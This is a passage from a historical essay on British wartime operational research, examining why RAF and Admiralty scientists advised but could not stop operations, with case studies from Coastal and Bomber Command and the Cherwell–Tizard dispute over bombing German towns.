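The scientists relied on figures that officers could check against their own records. Coastal Command's crews had written the attack reports that Williams used, the Admiralty knew which ships it had lost from which convoys, and Dowding already knew how many Hurricanes had failed to return. A staff officer who doubted a pattern the scientists had pointed out could recount the cases himself.

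Williams's forecast for the Bay of Biscay asked for more trust. He calculated the number of U-boats that patrols would sight roughly as follows:

sightings = hours flown × aircraft speed × effective width searched × surfaced U-boats per square mile

Coastal Command knew the first two quantities, but the scientists had to estimate at least one of the others. Even in the Bay, where conditions were unusually favourable, their estimate of U-boat density could be wrong by about 20 per cent. John Slessor, the commander-in-chief, later wrote that the Bay offensive was a battle and that nobody could forecast its result "by doing sums". The forecast was largely right for a time. Between May and the first week of August 1943, anti-submarine patrols sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22. The U-boats then went back to crossing the Bay submerged by day, and their losses fell almost to nothing. Slessor was less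 dismissive in his foreword to Waddington's book, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, where he gave Blackett, Williams, Larnder and others much of the credit for the victory.

Sound analysis also needed someone with enough standing to press for action. Early in 1918 Appleyard, a naval reserve officer who was an electrical engineer in civilian life, produced a mathematical analysis of how to defend ships in convoy. The Admiralty printed it, but nobody acted on it. According to *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, an article in the *Naval Review*, it lay in the Admiralty's vaults until after the Second World War. Blackett, by contrast, ran a department inside the Admiralty and could keep arguing for weeks. Dowding could take his case to the War Cabinet, where his scientists had no seat. Coastal Command's scientists likewise needed the command to ask the Admiralty for better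 explosives.

The French case shows a drawback of depending on a senior ally. A commander who adopts the scientists' figures will use the ones that support his position, and the people above him may never see the others. Larnder's section had no independent way to tell the War Cabinet that the graph covered only half the question.

Most of these changes were also easy to undo, which helped because an officer could agree to a trial without being sure that the scientists were right. Coastal Command could return to a deeper setting if the shallow one worked poorly, and the Admiralty could have gone back to convoys of 40 ships within weeks. Keeping fighters at home was also much easier to reverse than sending them to France, because a squadron held back one day could still go the next, while aircraft and pilots already sent might not come back.

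Some orders were openly provisional. Coastal Command's Tactical Instruction 41 allowed crews to release the new 600-pound bomb up to 40 seconds after a U-boat had submerged, but only "as a temporary measure" until there was enough data to judge the weapon. This caution was sensible, because the scientists made mistakes. Williams had wanted depth charges dropped close together, but by 1943 the section recommended a much wider spacing of 100 feet. The section also spent considerable effort promoting a low-level bombsight that failed, and was pessimistic about the Mark III, which proved the only successful visual sight for low bombing. Even so, crews sank more U-boats by judging the moment of release by eye than they did with a bombsight.

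## What was the rule meant to protect?

The scientists' mistakes did limited harm partly because an officer had to accept a recommendation before anyone acted on it. People who worked under this rule gave other reasons for it: one person should answer for the lives at stake, commanders knew things about battle that scientists did not, staffs would open their files to people who could not overrule them, and scientists would judge operations more fairly and discuss them more freely if they had not ordered those operations themselves. Some of these reasons support denying scientists power, while others instead support putting them in the same building as the staff or having a commander who trusted them.

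### One person to answer for lives

Commanders regularly sent people to their deaths on incomplete information. If an order needs the agreement of two people, each can blame the other when it goes wrong, and their superiors cannot tell whom to correct or replace. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), a textbook by two members of the US Navy's wartime research group, describes a division of work that avoids this problem. The scientist presents whatever he can measure. The executive adds considerations such as morale, politics and tradition, then makes the decision, which is both his right and his responsibility.

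Bomber Command wanted more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost, but measuring that ratio could not by itself settle which plan to choose. Suppose, with invented figures, that one plan would put 200 tons on a factory and lose four aircraft, while another would put 400 tons on it and lose ten. The first delivers 50 tons per aircraft lost and the second 40, so the first is more efficient by this measure. But if 200 tons will not stop the factory, a commander might reasonably choose the second plan and lose six more crews. He cannot learn from past raids whether stopping the factory is worth those six crews, so someone has to make that judgment and be accountable for it.

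Harold Larnder, who moved from Fighter Command to head Coastal Command's section in 1943, described the chain of responsibility in a paper that June. The commander-in-chief decided what the section should work on. The Air Ministry's Operational Research Centre passed reports between commands but had no authority over the sections, so the scientists did not become a second line of command from London.

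This is a good argument against letting scientists give orders or requiring their agreement to every order, but a weaker one against giving them a narrow power to stop something. If a scientist delayed a new depth-charge setting for safety trials, the scientist would be responsible for any U-boats that escaped in the meantime, and the commander for whatever happened once the setting came into use. Responsibility would be harder to assign if the commander, denied one tactic, chose a worse one and blamed the scientist.

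The argument also assumes that a commander's superiors can find out what advice he received. If he rejects good advice and they never learn of it, they may hold him responsible for a bad result but not for ignoring the advice.

### What commanders knew about people

Air Marshal John Slessor defended the commander's judgement when he argued against Williams's plan for the Bay of Biscay. He told the government's anti-U-boat committee that he objected to "strategy by slide rule". In his memoirs, which Weapons and Warfare quotes, he wrote that the most important factors in any battle were leadership, morale, courage and skill, which no formula could express. The Naval Submarine League also quotes him as wanting scientists to keep to their own trade.

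Slessor nevertheless called operational research essential to any modern air force in war or peace, in a tribute printed in the Air Ministry history. He thought a scientist's habit of objective analysis could be as useful for tactics as for equipment, and that officers, with much else to do, could not be expected to match it. But he insisted that slide-rule strategy could only supplement the judgement that came from years of studying and fighting wars, and that it was the professional officer's business to know how men reacted to "fear, fatigue and discomfort".

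Slessor claimed that nobody could forecast a battle by calculation, and for a few months in 1943 the sinkings in the Bay were evidence against this. He also claimed that a commander must allow for whatever the calculation leaves out, and he was right about that. Williams's formula for sightings, for example, treats the width of sea that a crew can search as fixed, but a commander might know that it shrinks when tired crews have stared at empty water for hours.

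However, scientists could study tired crews too, and they often studied people. In early 1940, non-commissioned wireless operators compared radar reports in Fighter Command's filter room, and many did the job badly. The scientists recommended giving the work to commissioned officers, partly because the operators lacked the authority to deal with radar stations and plotters. The command agreed after some discussion. Officers might have been expected to make this judgement about rank and deference themselves.

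Fighter Command's scientists also analysed thousands of films from cameras in fighters to measure how well pilots judged the range and direction of their targets. The share of combats that ended with the enemy aircraft destroyed rose from 15 per cent in 1942 to 50 per cent by 1944. The command's training staff deserve much of the credit, and aircraft and weapons had also improved, but the films let instructors see whether their methods were working. In Australia, researchers knew that aircrew casualties were considerably higher during the first ten flights of a tour. Some naval officers also thought that Slessor's human factors were no longer enough. According to Weapons and Warfare, Captain Gilbert Roberts had insisted on this to Commander Gretton, who led convoy escorts in the Atlantic.

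Larnder took a more balanced view than Slessor. He told his staff that a scientist, who "surely cannot believe himself to be omniscient", should be as sure of the serving officer's special knowledge as of his own. But this does not settle who should have the last word, because one could equally conclude that neither should act without the other, which is an argument for sign-off. To defend the rule, Slessor also needed to show that the officer's knowledge should prevail when the two conflict. That is plausible for decisions about a particular night's raid, where the weather, the state of the crews and the enemy's response all matter, but much less plausible when the question is whether a depth charge will damage the aircraft that drops it.

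### Opening the files

An officer who thinks scientists may use his records to block his plans has a reason to withhold those records or tidy them up. Economists have since modelled this incentive formally. On this view, scientists were shown so many records because they had little power to act on them. Bomber Command's section had access to all information about past operations but never had the power to stop an operation.

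The maintenance studies show how far this access could go. In July 1943 some of Fighter Command's researchers went to live with No. 157 Squadron, which flew Mosquito night fighters from Hunsdon. Every quarter of an hour they recorded what each maintenance man was doing. According to the Air Ministry history, the squadron soon accepted them as part of the station. The men had some reason to be wary, because the study was part of a search for savings in manpower, and they probably accepted the observers mainly because they had got used to them. They might have been less relaxed if the observers had also been able to give them orders.

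Fighter Command's section did worse work after it moved away from headquarters to Garston in the same year. This is better evidence about access, because the scientists were only advisers in both places and the move changed their distance from the staff. It therefore supports keeping scientists close to the staff, but does not show that officers shared information because the scientists lacked power. The Air Ministry history draws much the same lesson, using Garston to support Arthur Harris's remark that scientists were most useful when they shared the life of a command.

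Besides distance and the growth of routine statistics, staff changes may have contributed to the decline. Larnder left the section that year, and new sections elsewhere had been taking its experienced members. Schoolmasters with degrees in physics or mathematics often replaced them. These losses could have lowered the quality of the section's work even if it had not moved.

Lack of power did not guarantee scientists access either. General Montgomery turned down the team that the Army's scientific adviser offered him, even though the team could not have overruled him. Coastal Command's staff left the scientists out of the meeting on the 600-pound bomb, although the scientists had no power to veto the bomb.

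### Judging other people's decisions

Someone who has ordered an operation usually wants it to have worked. Morse and Kimball thought that having to make decisions about an operation partly conflicted with having to look at it impersonally. In their experience, a trained researcher who moved into an executive post lost much of his value as a researcher, though he might become an excellent executive. They also wanted to interest executives in the new method, which gave them a reason to stress that scientists would not take over.

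By the summer of 1941, Bomber Command had claimed to have put several German oil plants out of action, but reconnaissance photographs showed that some were undamaged and working. The Prime Minister's statisticians, who exposed the crews' mistaken claims that summer, worked outside the command. They could be blunt because they did not depend on its commander, though their lack of power over him probably mattered less.

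Donald Bennett, who led the Pathfinder Force that flew ahead of the other bombers to mark targets, did not think scientists were impartial. In his memoir *Pathfinder*, he complained that they tended to start with preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them "regardless whether they were right or wrong", and that a scientist determined to prove something was extremely difficult to stop. The Air Ministry history puts Bennett among a small minority of officers who held this view.

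Bennett may have had a personal reason for his irritation, because Bomber Command's scientists had assessed his own force. They looked at 26 raids that it led between August 1942 and January 1943. The force did not find the target in any of the six raids flown in bad weather, and it found the target in six of the eleven flown in moderate weather. The other nine took place in good weather. The scientists judged that only nine of the 26 raids had gone better than earlier results suggested they would. In those nine, 41 per cent of the aircraft sent had attacked the target area, compared with an expected 25 per cent. The scientists gave the force credit where it had improved and explained that it still lacked satisfactory markers, so they do not seem to have been trying to prove a preconceived idea.

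Oboe is a better example for Bennett. Its two ground stations tracked an aircraft by radio and signalled the crew when to release their bombs. It was very accurate, but each pair of stations could handle only one aircraft at a time, so it seemed useful mainly against small targets such as battleships. Dickins suggested that a few aircraft use Oboe to mark a target for the rest, and his deputy, G. A. Roberts, worked out the details. Their section then estimated that raids using Oboe in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as earlier raids led by the Pathfinder Force.

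Oboe was a success, and a few Oboe raids did many times more damage than numerous earlier attacks. But the scientists were assessing their own idea, and some of the gain may have come from better markers and more practice. Although they had no executive authority, they had as much reason as any officer to want the idea to work. Blackett's rule that a scientist should recommend only what he would do himself makes this worse, because he has to commit himself before he sees the result. The failed bombsight that Coastal Command's scientists promoted at length may also be an example of what Bennett had in mind.

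The best protection was that people other than the scientists produced much of the evidence. The intelligence branch at Bomber Command's headquarters plotted most of the photographs, a separate unit reported on damage from the air, and a department of the Ministry of Home Security made more detailed damage assessments. An officer who distrusted the scientists could check their conclusions against these sources. Scientists with the power to stop an operation could be checked in the same way, provided that the people who approved a tactic were not the only ones judging whether it had worked. The check would probably be needed more in that case, because a scientist who has formally blocked or approved something has more to lose by admitting a mistake.

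### The court jester's privilege

Larnder's paper of June 1943 dealt mainly with what scientists could put in reports and who could read them. Inside the command, a draft could be forceful and could criticise almost anything. The section enjoyed "the one supreme privilege of the court jester of old", because it could say things that would have insulted the sovereign if anyone else had said them. Larnder told his staff to use the privilege on occasion but never to abuse it.

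The comparison suggests that a lack of power might help people speak freely. A king can laugh at a jester's criticism because the jester cannot act on it, but the same words from a duke with an army might be a threat. A commander may likewise find it easier to hear that his tactics are failing from someone who cannot stop them. But Larnder's condition for letting the scientists write freely was that the report be "for the Command's eyes only", which restricted their audience rather than their power.

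Even inside the command, before a draft went to senior officers, the scientists normally attached comments from every branch it concerned. Larnder wanted them to consult those branches so thoroughly beforehand that the branches would have little left to say except that they agreed. To circulate a report, the section sent the draft to the branch most concerned, suggested who should receive it, and asked the branch to draft a covering letter. Once the section and the branch had agreed on the letter and the wording, both documents went to the commander-in-chief or his Senior Air Staff Officer for approval.

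This procedure let officers correct mistakes and let the commander read a criticism together with the reply to it. But the branch under criticism also helped settle the report's wording and had a say in who would read it.

The rules were stricter for reports sent outside the command. No report could leave without a covering letter from the air staff, except by special permission. Larnder thought this reasonable, since the letter would give the report more weight with both scientists and officers. He thought that if the letter did not support the findings, the section should conclude that it had failed its command, because it had not convinced the staff on an important point. By this standard, every disagreement is the scientists' failure, even when the staff are wrong.

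Larnder also told authors when to rewrite a report for outside readers. His example was an imagined investigation that found both the best way to use a piece of equipment and that the command had consistently used it poorly. He wanted other commands to learn the best method from the new version without being able to work out that anyone had used the wrong one. So the scientists could be candid inside the command partly because they agreed to keep its failings from everyone else.

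If the scientists had written up the depth-charge study in this way, outside readers would have learned that charges should explode near the surface, but not how badly the old setting had worked, which was the main reason to hurry the new fuse. Another command would have had less reason to check whether it was making a similar mistake, and the Air Ministry would have found it harder to judge how well the commander was doing. This weakens the argument that one person should answer for the result, because the people he answered to might never see the evidence against him.

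Blackett's 1941 note was less restrictive. He wanted reports on operations to circulate widely unless secrecy prevented it, and thought aircrews should read them to improve their tactics. Larnder also cared about security and wanted useful lessons to reach other commands, but his rewriting rule protected a command from embarrassment. Senior scientists from different commands still met on the Prime Minister's committees on U-boats and night air defence, and in 1943 they also held a few semi-official meetings at the Royal Society under the physicist Charles Darwin. They could tell each other things there that they might not have been allowed to circulate on paper.

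Lack of power did not make everyone candid. In his Web of Stories recordings, Freeman Dyson said that the section's only function was to find out what was really going on and tell Harris what he was doing wrong, and that Dickins never did so. Dyson was a junior member and could not have known everything Dickins said in private, and the section did press for more varied bomber routes long before headquarters was willing to order them. But Dyson recalled that the scientists at the Admiralty and Coastal Command were highly critical of Bomber Command, and that his own section had no contact with Blackett. Those scientists had no more formal power than Dickins. They may have been braver, or may have found it easier to criticise a command that was not their own.

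### Closeness, trust and power

Much of what made the scientists useful had little to do with the power to stop anything. Morse and Kimball give a trivial example from an army field kitchen. Soldiers queued to clean their mess kits at four tubs, two for washing and two for rinsing. An analyst on his first day noticed that washing took about three times as long as rinsing, and suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. The change let 50% more men get through, and on most days the queue disappeared. Many soldiers had probably noticed the same thing, but their suggestions, unlike the analyst's, never reached anyone who could rearrange the tubs.

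The five defences differ in what they relied on and in how much the power to stop an operation would have weakened them.

| Defence | What it relied on | Effect of giving the scientist a power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One person answers for lives | A single source of orders, and superiors who can see the advice | Small if the power is narrow and its grounds are stated; serious if it covers every order |
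| The commander knows more about battle | The commander having the last word on questions of morale, fatigue and timing | Serious for those questions; small for technical dangers that the scientist understands better |
| Staffs open their records | Working close together, and trust | Possibly serious, if officers start to hide or tidy their records |
| The scientist judges fairly | Independence from the decision, and evidence gathered by others | Some, because he now has a decision of his own to defend |
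| The scientist speaks freely | Confidentiality, and a commander willing to listen | Uncertain; he may seem more of a threat, but he is also harder to ignore |

The first two defences do require that scientists not run operations, but the other three depend much more on working conditions, some of which conflict. Scientists who live and work at a headquarters see more of its records, but they grow loyal to its people and projects. The Prime Minister's statisticians had no stake in Bomber Command's reputation, but they did not work beside the staff who planned the raids.

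None of the RAF's sections had a formal power to stop an operation, so the wartime record cannot show how much the lack of that power contributed. Comparing Stanmore with Garston can show whether distance mattered. Comparing Coastal Command with Bomber Command can show whether it mattered who the commanders and heads of section were, and how closely the scientists worked with the staff. To learn whether officers would have withheld their files from a scientist who could stop an operation, one would have to look at places where somebody had that power.

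## What did the rule cost, and did a scientist with power do better?

Because the RAF's scientists could not stop an operation, a command could make a decision without asking them. The head of a section could soften or withhold his staff's findings, and a scientist who thought a policy wrong could go on serving it because someone else had made the decision. One scientist in wartime London, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell from 1941), did have something close to power. He was Winston Churchill's personal adviser, and he used that position to argue for bombing German cities.

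### A bomb chosen without the scientists

No scientist attended the meeting at which Coastal Command decided to develop its 600-pound bomb. The air staff wanted a bigger bomb that could explode farther from a U-boat and still destroy it. The scientists wanted more explosions along the "stick", the line of charges that an aircraft dropped in one attack. According to the Air Ministry history, a 100-pound bomb would have been better if the depth charge had needed replacing.

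Smaller bombs could be better against a U-boat on the surface, whose depth is known, because the same total weight of bombs covers far more water. Suppose that a 250-pound charge destroys a U-boat within 18 feet, and that this distance grows with the cube root of the weight. A 600-pound bomb then has a lethal radius of about 24 feet and a 100-pound bomb one of about 13 feet. An aircraft with 3,000 pounds to drop can carry five 600-pound bombs, twelve 250-pound charges or thirty 100-pound bombs. Laid end to end, their lethal zones stretch for about 240, 430 and 800 feet respectively.

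Photographs of attacks then showed that the main problem was aim, not bomb size. Crews believed they were missing by about 20 yards along the line of flight, and the air staff thought this reasonable, but the real error was 50 to 60 yards, so six extra feet of lethal radius would help little. Much of the error was systematic. Crews allowed too much for the U-boat's forward movement, so the middle of the average stick fell some 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Crews could improve their aim without a new bomb. The scientists also calculated that their wider spacing would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 19 to 26 per cent.

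A veto would have stopped the 600-pound bomb if it had covered weapons development and the scientists had heard of the plan in time. But a seat at the meeting might have been enough, since the command accepted their advice on spacing without being forced to. A veto would also have let the scientists block equipment they misjudged, such as the Mark III bombsight.

### Advice that stopped with the head of the section

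At Bomber Command, scientists reached the commander through Basil Dickins, whom Freeman Dyson considered the obstacle. Dyson joined the section in July 1943, aged 19, and worked on bomber losses under Reuben Smeed. Both men wanted to remove two gun turrets from each heavy bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. In *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006), Dyson estimated that this would have made the bombers 50 miles an hour faster and greatly reduced their time over Germany. He had also found that experienced crews no longer survived better than new ones, which suggested that the gunners' skill made little difference. The command never accepted this result and told crews that experience improved their chances.

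This was only indirect evidence against the turrets, since German pilots might have attacked more boldly if nobody could fire back. But the proposal could have saved lives even if the guns gave some protection. With five men in each aircraft instead of seven, Bomber Command could have lost 40 per cent more aircraft on the same number of flights before it lost more men. If the extra speed had instead cut losses from 4 to 3 per cent of aircraft on each operation, a crew's chance of completing a tour of 30 operations would have risen from 29 to 40 per cent.

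A trial could have settled the question, and Dyson had already worked out how to analyse one. Some bombers carried Monica, a tail radar that warned of aircraft behind them. For each raid and type of bomber, he calculated how many aircraft with Monica the command would have lost if the device made no difference, and subtracted this from the actual number lost. He then added up the differences, and also their variances, which measure how much the differences could vary by chance. The total difference was slightly above zero and smaller than the square root of the total variance, so he concluded that Monica was worthless. Nobody could make the same comparison for turrets until some squadrons flew without them.

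According to Dyson, Dickins never had the courage to press the proposal on Arthur Harris, partly because of his position. Blackett had a safe academic job, so he could threaten to resign if commanders ignored him, and the admirals respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins was a career civil servant and had neither advantage.

In *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*, excerpts from his memoir *Disturbing the Universe*, Dyson (1979) recalled a more troubling incident. A sergeant brought Dickins a plot of a raid on Frankfurt, with a three-mile circle drawn around the aiming point. Dickins remarked that very few bombs were inside it and told her to change it to a five-mile circle, which has nearly three times the area, before the plot went to Harris.

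Mike O'Loughlin, who shared Dyson's office, had more success with the Lancaster's escape hatch. Dyson gave the share of men who escaped from bombers that the Germans shot down:

| Aircraft | Share who escaped |
|---|---|
| American bombers, by day | about 50 per cent |
| Halifax and Stirling, by night | about 25 per cent |
| Lancaster, by night | 15 per cent |

Daylight could help explain the American figure, but not the gap between the British types. The Lancaster's hatch was 22 inches wide and the Halifax's 24, and men had to squeeze through in the dark wearing bulky flying suits and parachute harnesses. Two inches may not account for the whole gap, since the aircraft differed in other ways. But if the Lancaster's survival rate had matched the Halifax's, ten more of every 100 men shot down in it would have lived. O'Loughlin campaigned for two years before the command enlarged the hatch.

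Dyson blamed the delay on commanders who did not take the problem seriously. Production may also have been an obstacle, judging by a better-documented case in the Air Ministry history. The section believed that bombers often caught fire because a single shot ignited the vapour in a partly empty fuel tank, and wanted to fill the empty space with nitrogen. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, fired one incendiary round into each of two partly empty tanks, and both exploded. After long discussions, Bomber Command agreed with its scientists and in April 1943 demanded the change for all its four-engined aircraft. The first aircraft with nitrogen did not fly on operations until April 1944, and then had to be withdrawn because of defects. Little more had come of the idea by the end of the war.

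Dyson also told his story from memory, decades later, and his versions differ. In his 1979 memoir, he wrote that the section theorised that German fighters were using upward-firing guns, which would explain why experience no longer saved crews. In a recording for Web of Stories, he said that the section discovered these guns only after the war, and in 2006 he called this the section's greatest failure. His casualty totals are at least consistent with each other. He counted 47,130 men killed on operations and 12,790 who baled out and survived, which gives the overall escape rate of 21.3 per cent he quoted.

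Even if Dyson was right about everything, a veto alone would not have removed the turrets. He and Smeed wanted to change aircraft that were already flying, so a veto could have helped only if its holder had grounded the bombers until the command gave way. Dickins would presumably have held that power, and on Dyson's account he was the person least likely to use it. The power to approve the Lancaster's design might have produced a wider hatch, but only if someone had insisted on it before production began, and the survival figures that exposed the problem did not exist until the Germans had shot down many Lancasters.

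### What Harris thought of his scientists

Harris wrote that the section had "been of great value during the war" and that fighting a modern war without one would be "unthinkable". His praise is weak evidence that its members told him hard truths, since Dyson complained that Dickins told Harris what he wanted to hear. But Harris did act on their advice about Oboe and raids on light summer nights. The command also tested Kilfrost, a de-icing paste. Half the force spread it on the front edges of the wings and control surfaces, and the other half spread it only on the control surfaces. Losses were the same, so the command stopped putting the heavy paste on the wings.

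These questions were all about how to bomb, not whether to go on bombing cities. In *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, Dyson said that nobody ever told the command that its basic strategy was wrong. His account and Harris's praise can both be fair, because the section was useful on methods but probably said nothing about strategy.

Stories of ignored advice also tend to feature advice that looks right in hindsight. Nobody tested the turret proposal, and it might have failed in a trial, as the low-level bombsight promoted by Coastal Command's scientists did. Good advice could go out of date too. In 1942 Bomber Command's section found that experience helped crews survive, and the command warmly accepted this, but according to Dyson it was no longer true by 1944. To work out how much harm the rule did, one would have to count all the advice that commanders refused, including the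 bad advice they were right to refuse.

### Staying silent

By January 1944 Dyson had seen from the bomb plots that Bomber Command was losing the battle of Berlin, and he went on with his calculations. The crews were being told they were winning. Harris sent 16 heavy attacks against the city between November 1943 and March 1944. Bomber Command lost 492 bombers and more than 3,000 aircrew in these attacks, and Berlin's industrial production continued to increase.

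In another part of the memoir, excerpted as *Freeman Dyson on the Bombing of Civilians* (1979), he described giving up one moral position after another. He began the war opposed to all violence. After a year he opposed only bombing, and later only the indiscriminate bombing of cities. When he found that Bomber Command was bombing cities indiscriminately, he told himself that it was helping to win the war. When he stopped believing this, he told himself that he was at least trying to save the crews. By the spring of 1945 he had run out of excuses. He wrote that he had saved no lives, while O'Loughlin had saved many.

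Dyson was probably too hard on himself. He was barely out of his teens, and in 1944 he measured the brightness of the night sky so that planners could route bombers away from the summer twilight. But he also made the broader point that the command's division of work kept the man aiming the bombs, the officer handling the paperwork and Dyson himself, who calculated probabilities, from feeling personally responsible for the people they killed. He thought Harris brutal, but credited him with being "willing to take responsibility for the evil that he did". The main defence of the rule was that one person should answer for the result, but Dyson saw that this could let everyone else feel they did not have to answer for it.

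The bombing of Berlin is the best case for giving scientists the power to stop an operation. Cloud hid the city for weeks at a time, so the command could not photograph the damage. A scientist who could suspend the attacks until photographs showed they were working might have saved many crews. He would have needed authority over the command's main campaign, and enough support from the Air Staff and the government to resist Harris. Harris could have replied that the previous summer's raids had destroyed much of Hamburg, and that the next raid might do the same to Berlin.

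But a veto would not have answered Dyson's moral objection. He was too junior to have held one, and whoever did hold it would have shared responsibility for every raid they allowed. It would have helped Dyson more to have someone outside the command to whom he could safely show the bomb plots.

### Cherwell's arithmetic

Cherwell, by contrast, could take figures directly to Churchill from his staff of statisticians, who had exposed the bomber crews' mistaken claims in 1941. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers (2024), he sent the material as personal minutes, often with a recommendation or a draft for Churchill to sign.

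On 30 March 1942 he sent Churchill a minute on what bombing could do to Germany. He started from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns, where a ton of bombs on a built-up area had made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber could expect to fly about 14 sorties in its lifetime with three tons of bombs each time, or about 40 tons in all. Britain expected to build some 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Cherwell assumed that half their bombs would hit the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants, where 22 million people lived. His sum was roughly this:

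people made homeless = bombers × tons per bomber × share on target × people per ton

10,000 × 40 × ½ × (100 to 200) = 20 to 40 million

Most people in those towns would therefore lose their homes. Cherwell added that people seemed to mind this more than the deaths of friends or even relatives, and that there was little doubt it "would break the spirit of the people".

The figures for British towns may have been provisional. In February David Butt, one of Cherwell's assistants, had asked the zoologist Solly Zuckerman to define some figures on casualties, bomb tonnage and housing density that Zuckerman had prepared for Cherwell. The archive's summary of Butt's letter (Butt 1942, *Letter, D.M.B. Butt to SZ, 24/2/42*) suggests that the report on the survey of Birmingham and Hull was not yet available.

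Henry Tizard, who had chaired the air defence committee before the war, went through the calculation in April. The aircraft programme allowed for only 8,115 bombers after Coastal Command received its share, and factories usually delivered no more than 85 per cent of what they promised. He also objected that if every bomber flew its 14 sorties by the middle of 1943, all of them would be gone by then, leaving Bomber Command no stronger than when it started, which he considered unthinkable. Finally, he disputed Cherwell's expectation that modern equipment would make large towns easy to find. Gee had a limited range and would not work for long before the Germans jammed it, and he did not expect new radar aids until the following April.

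| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers available by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Bombs dropped | about 400,000 tons | about 200,000 tons |
| Share hitting built-up areas | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Bombs on the 58 towns | about 200,000 tons | 50,000 tons |
| Damage compared with British towns | ten times that in Hull | three or four times that in Hull and Birmingham |

Cherwell also made the mistake of ignoring that later bombs would often fall on houses that earlier ones had destroyed. If the bombs fell at random, the share of people who kept their homes would be about e^(−x), where x is the simple total of people made homeless divided by the 22 million inhabitants. His 200,000 tons would still have made 60 to 84 per cent of them homeless, compared with 20 to 37 per cent for Tizard's 50,000 tons. The two men's disagreement about the number of bombers and their accuracy therefore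 mattered much more than this mistake.

In *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, Tizard (1942) concluded that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. Blackett, by then at the Admiralty, thought Cherwell's estimate 600 per cent too high. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), a report of a lecture by the novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow, the post-war bombing survey found it ten times too high. Part of that gap probably arose because Britain never built some of the bombers and sent others elsewhere, not just because Cherwell misjudged what bombs do to towns. The American survey also judged Allied air power as a whole to have been decisive in western Europe, though Allied air power included much more than British attacks on housing.

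Cherwell hardly defended his numbers. He told Tizard that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to spare Churchill the arithmetic. But in *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, Cherwell (1942) also argued that bombing on the scale of Tizard's lower figures would still be catastrophic for Germany. Tizard doubted that the damage would force Germany to surrender, though he had not denied that it would be severe. No figures from Hull could show whether Germany would surrender.

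### Who decided to bomb the towns

The policy was already in place when Cherwell wrote his minute. On 14 February 1942, more than six weeks earlier, the Air Staff had ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The next day Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, made clear that crews were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or factories. The government's Defence Committee had accepted the principle of area bombing in 1941, and Churchill had agreed to resume the offensive. Harris took over Bomber Command a week after the order and carried it out.

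The Air Staff also had its own estimates. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, compared Cherwell's tonnage figure with one from Arthur Tedder, another senior air officer. He found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. Baker was director of bomber operations, so he was hardly a neutral judge.

Cherwell's minute mattered because of its timing. The Navy wanted long-range bombers for the war at sea, and a senior minister had just told Parliament that the government was reviewing the use of heavy bombers. Churchill sent the minute to the Defence Committee on 9 April. Portal and Archibald Sinclair, the Secretary of State for Air, called it "simple, clear and convincing", but warned that the result would follow only if enough bombers were built, they survived long enough, half their bombs hit the target, and they were not diverted to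 other work. Tizard would dispute largely the same points.

The government then asked a judge, John Singleton, what bombing could achieve in 6, 12 and 18 months. He reported in May that bombing was unlikely to win the war by itself but might be decisive if Russia held out. He could not even establish how much German bombing had reduced British production. The head of the Navy quoted the report to argue for sending more aircraft to sea, and Portal replied that the report proved nothing. The quarrel went on, and during 1942 six of Bomber Command's squadrons moved to Coastal Command.

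Delay would have had a drawback too. The Air Staff expected Gee to be useful for six months at most, and the Germans were generally jamming it over Germany from August. A scientist who held up the offensive for three months to check Cherwell's figures would have used up half of those six months. Tizard might not have wanted to stop the offensive anyway. He told Sinclair that he did not "disagree fundamentally with the bombing policy", but feared that Britain would build too small a force to defeat Germany and would lose the war some other way in the meantime.

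### Snow's scientific overlord

Snow made the quarrel between Tizard and Lindemann famous in his 1960 Godkin lectures at Harvard, published as *Science and Government*. The two men had been friends as students in Germany, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960). Tizard later worked through official committees, while Lindemann relied on his social connections and his friendship with Churchill. Snow called Lindemann's approach "court politics", which he defined as "attempts to exert power through a man who possesses a concentration of power" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). He thought Lindemann and Churchill were the purest example possible.

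Snow believed that Tizard and Blackett had been right about bombing, and that the government had not just defeated the minority view but "squashed" it. The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961) praised his account and described Lindemann as clever but shallow. Snow's critics replied that he had been unfair to Lindemann, particularly over radar. The archive list *CSA. Correspondence with and concerning C.P. Snow* includes, among the responses to the book, a series on the quarrel that the physicist R. V. Jones wrote for *The Times*. Snow later conceded that Lindemann may have recognised the importance of radar from the start, but insisted that Lindemann had nearly ruined its development by giving priority to his own gadgets.

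According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, Snow thought the argument about Lindemann's character missed the point. In his view, even the wisest scientist in the world should not hold a position like Lindemann's: "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again."

The events of 1942 support this lesson less well than Snow thought. Tizard's objections reached the responsible minister, the Navy argued the same case for months, and a judge examined it. The Air Staff would have wanted to bomb German towns whatever Cherwell wrote. But Snow was right about the danger of Cherwell's position. Churchill trusted him far more than any scientist who might have corrected him, and Cherwell was not accountable for the bombers or the result. In 1941 Cherwell had used the same access to tell Churchill the unwelcome truth about night bombing, so whether his access did good or harm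 depended on whether he happened to be right.

If Churchill had given one scientist a veto over the use of heavy bombers in 1942, he would almost certainly have chosen Cherwell rather than Tizard or Blackett. Cherwell could have used it to keep the six squadrons from going to Coastal Command.

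## What does economic theory say about keeping experts as advisers?

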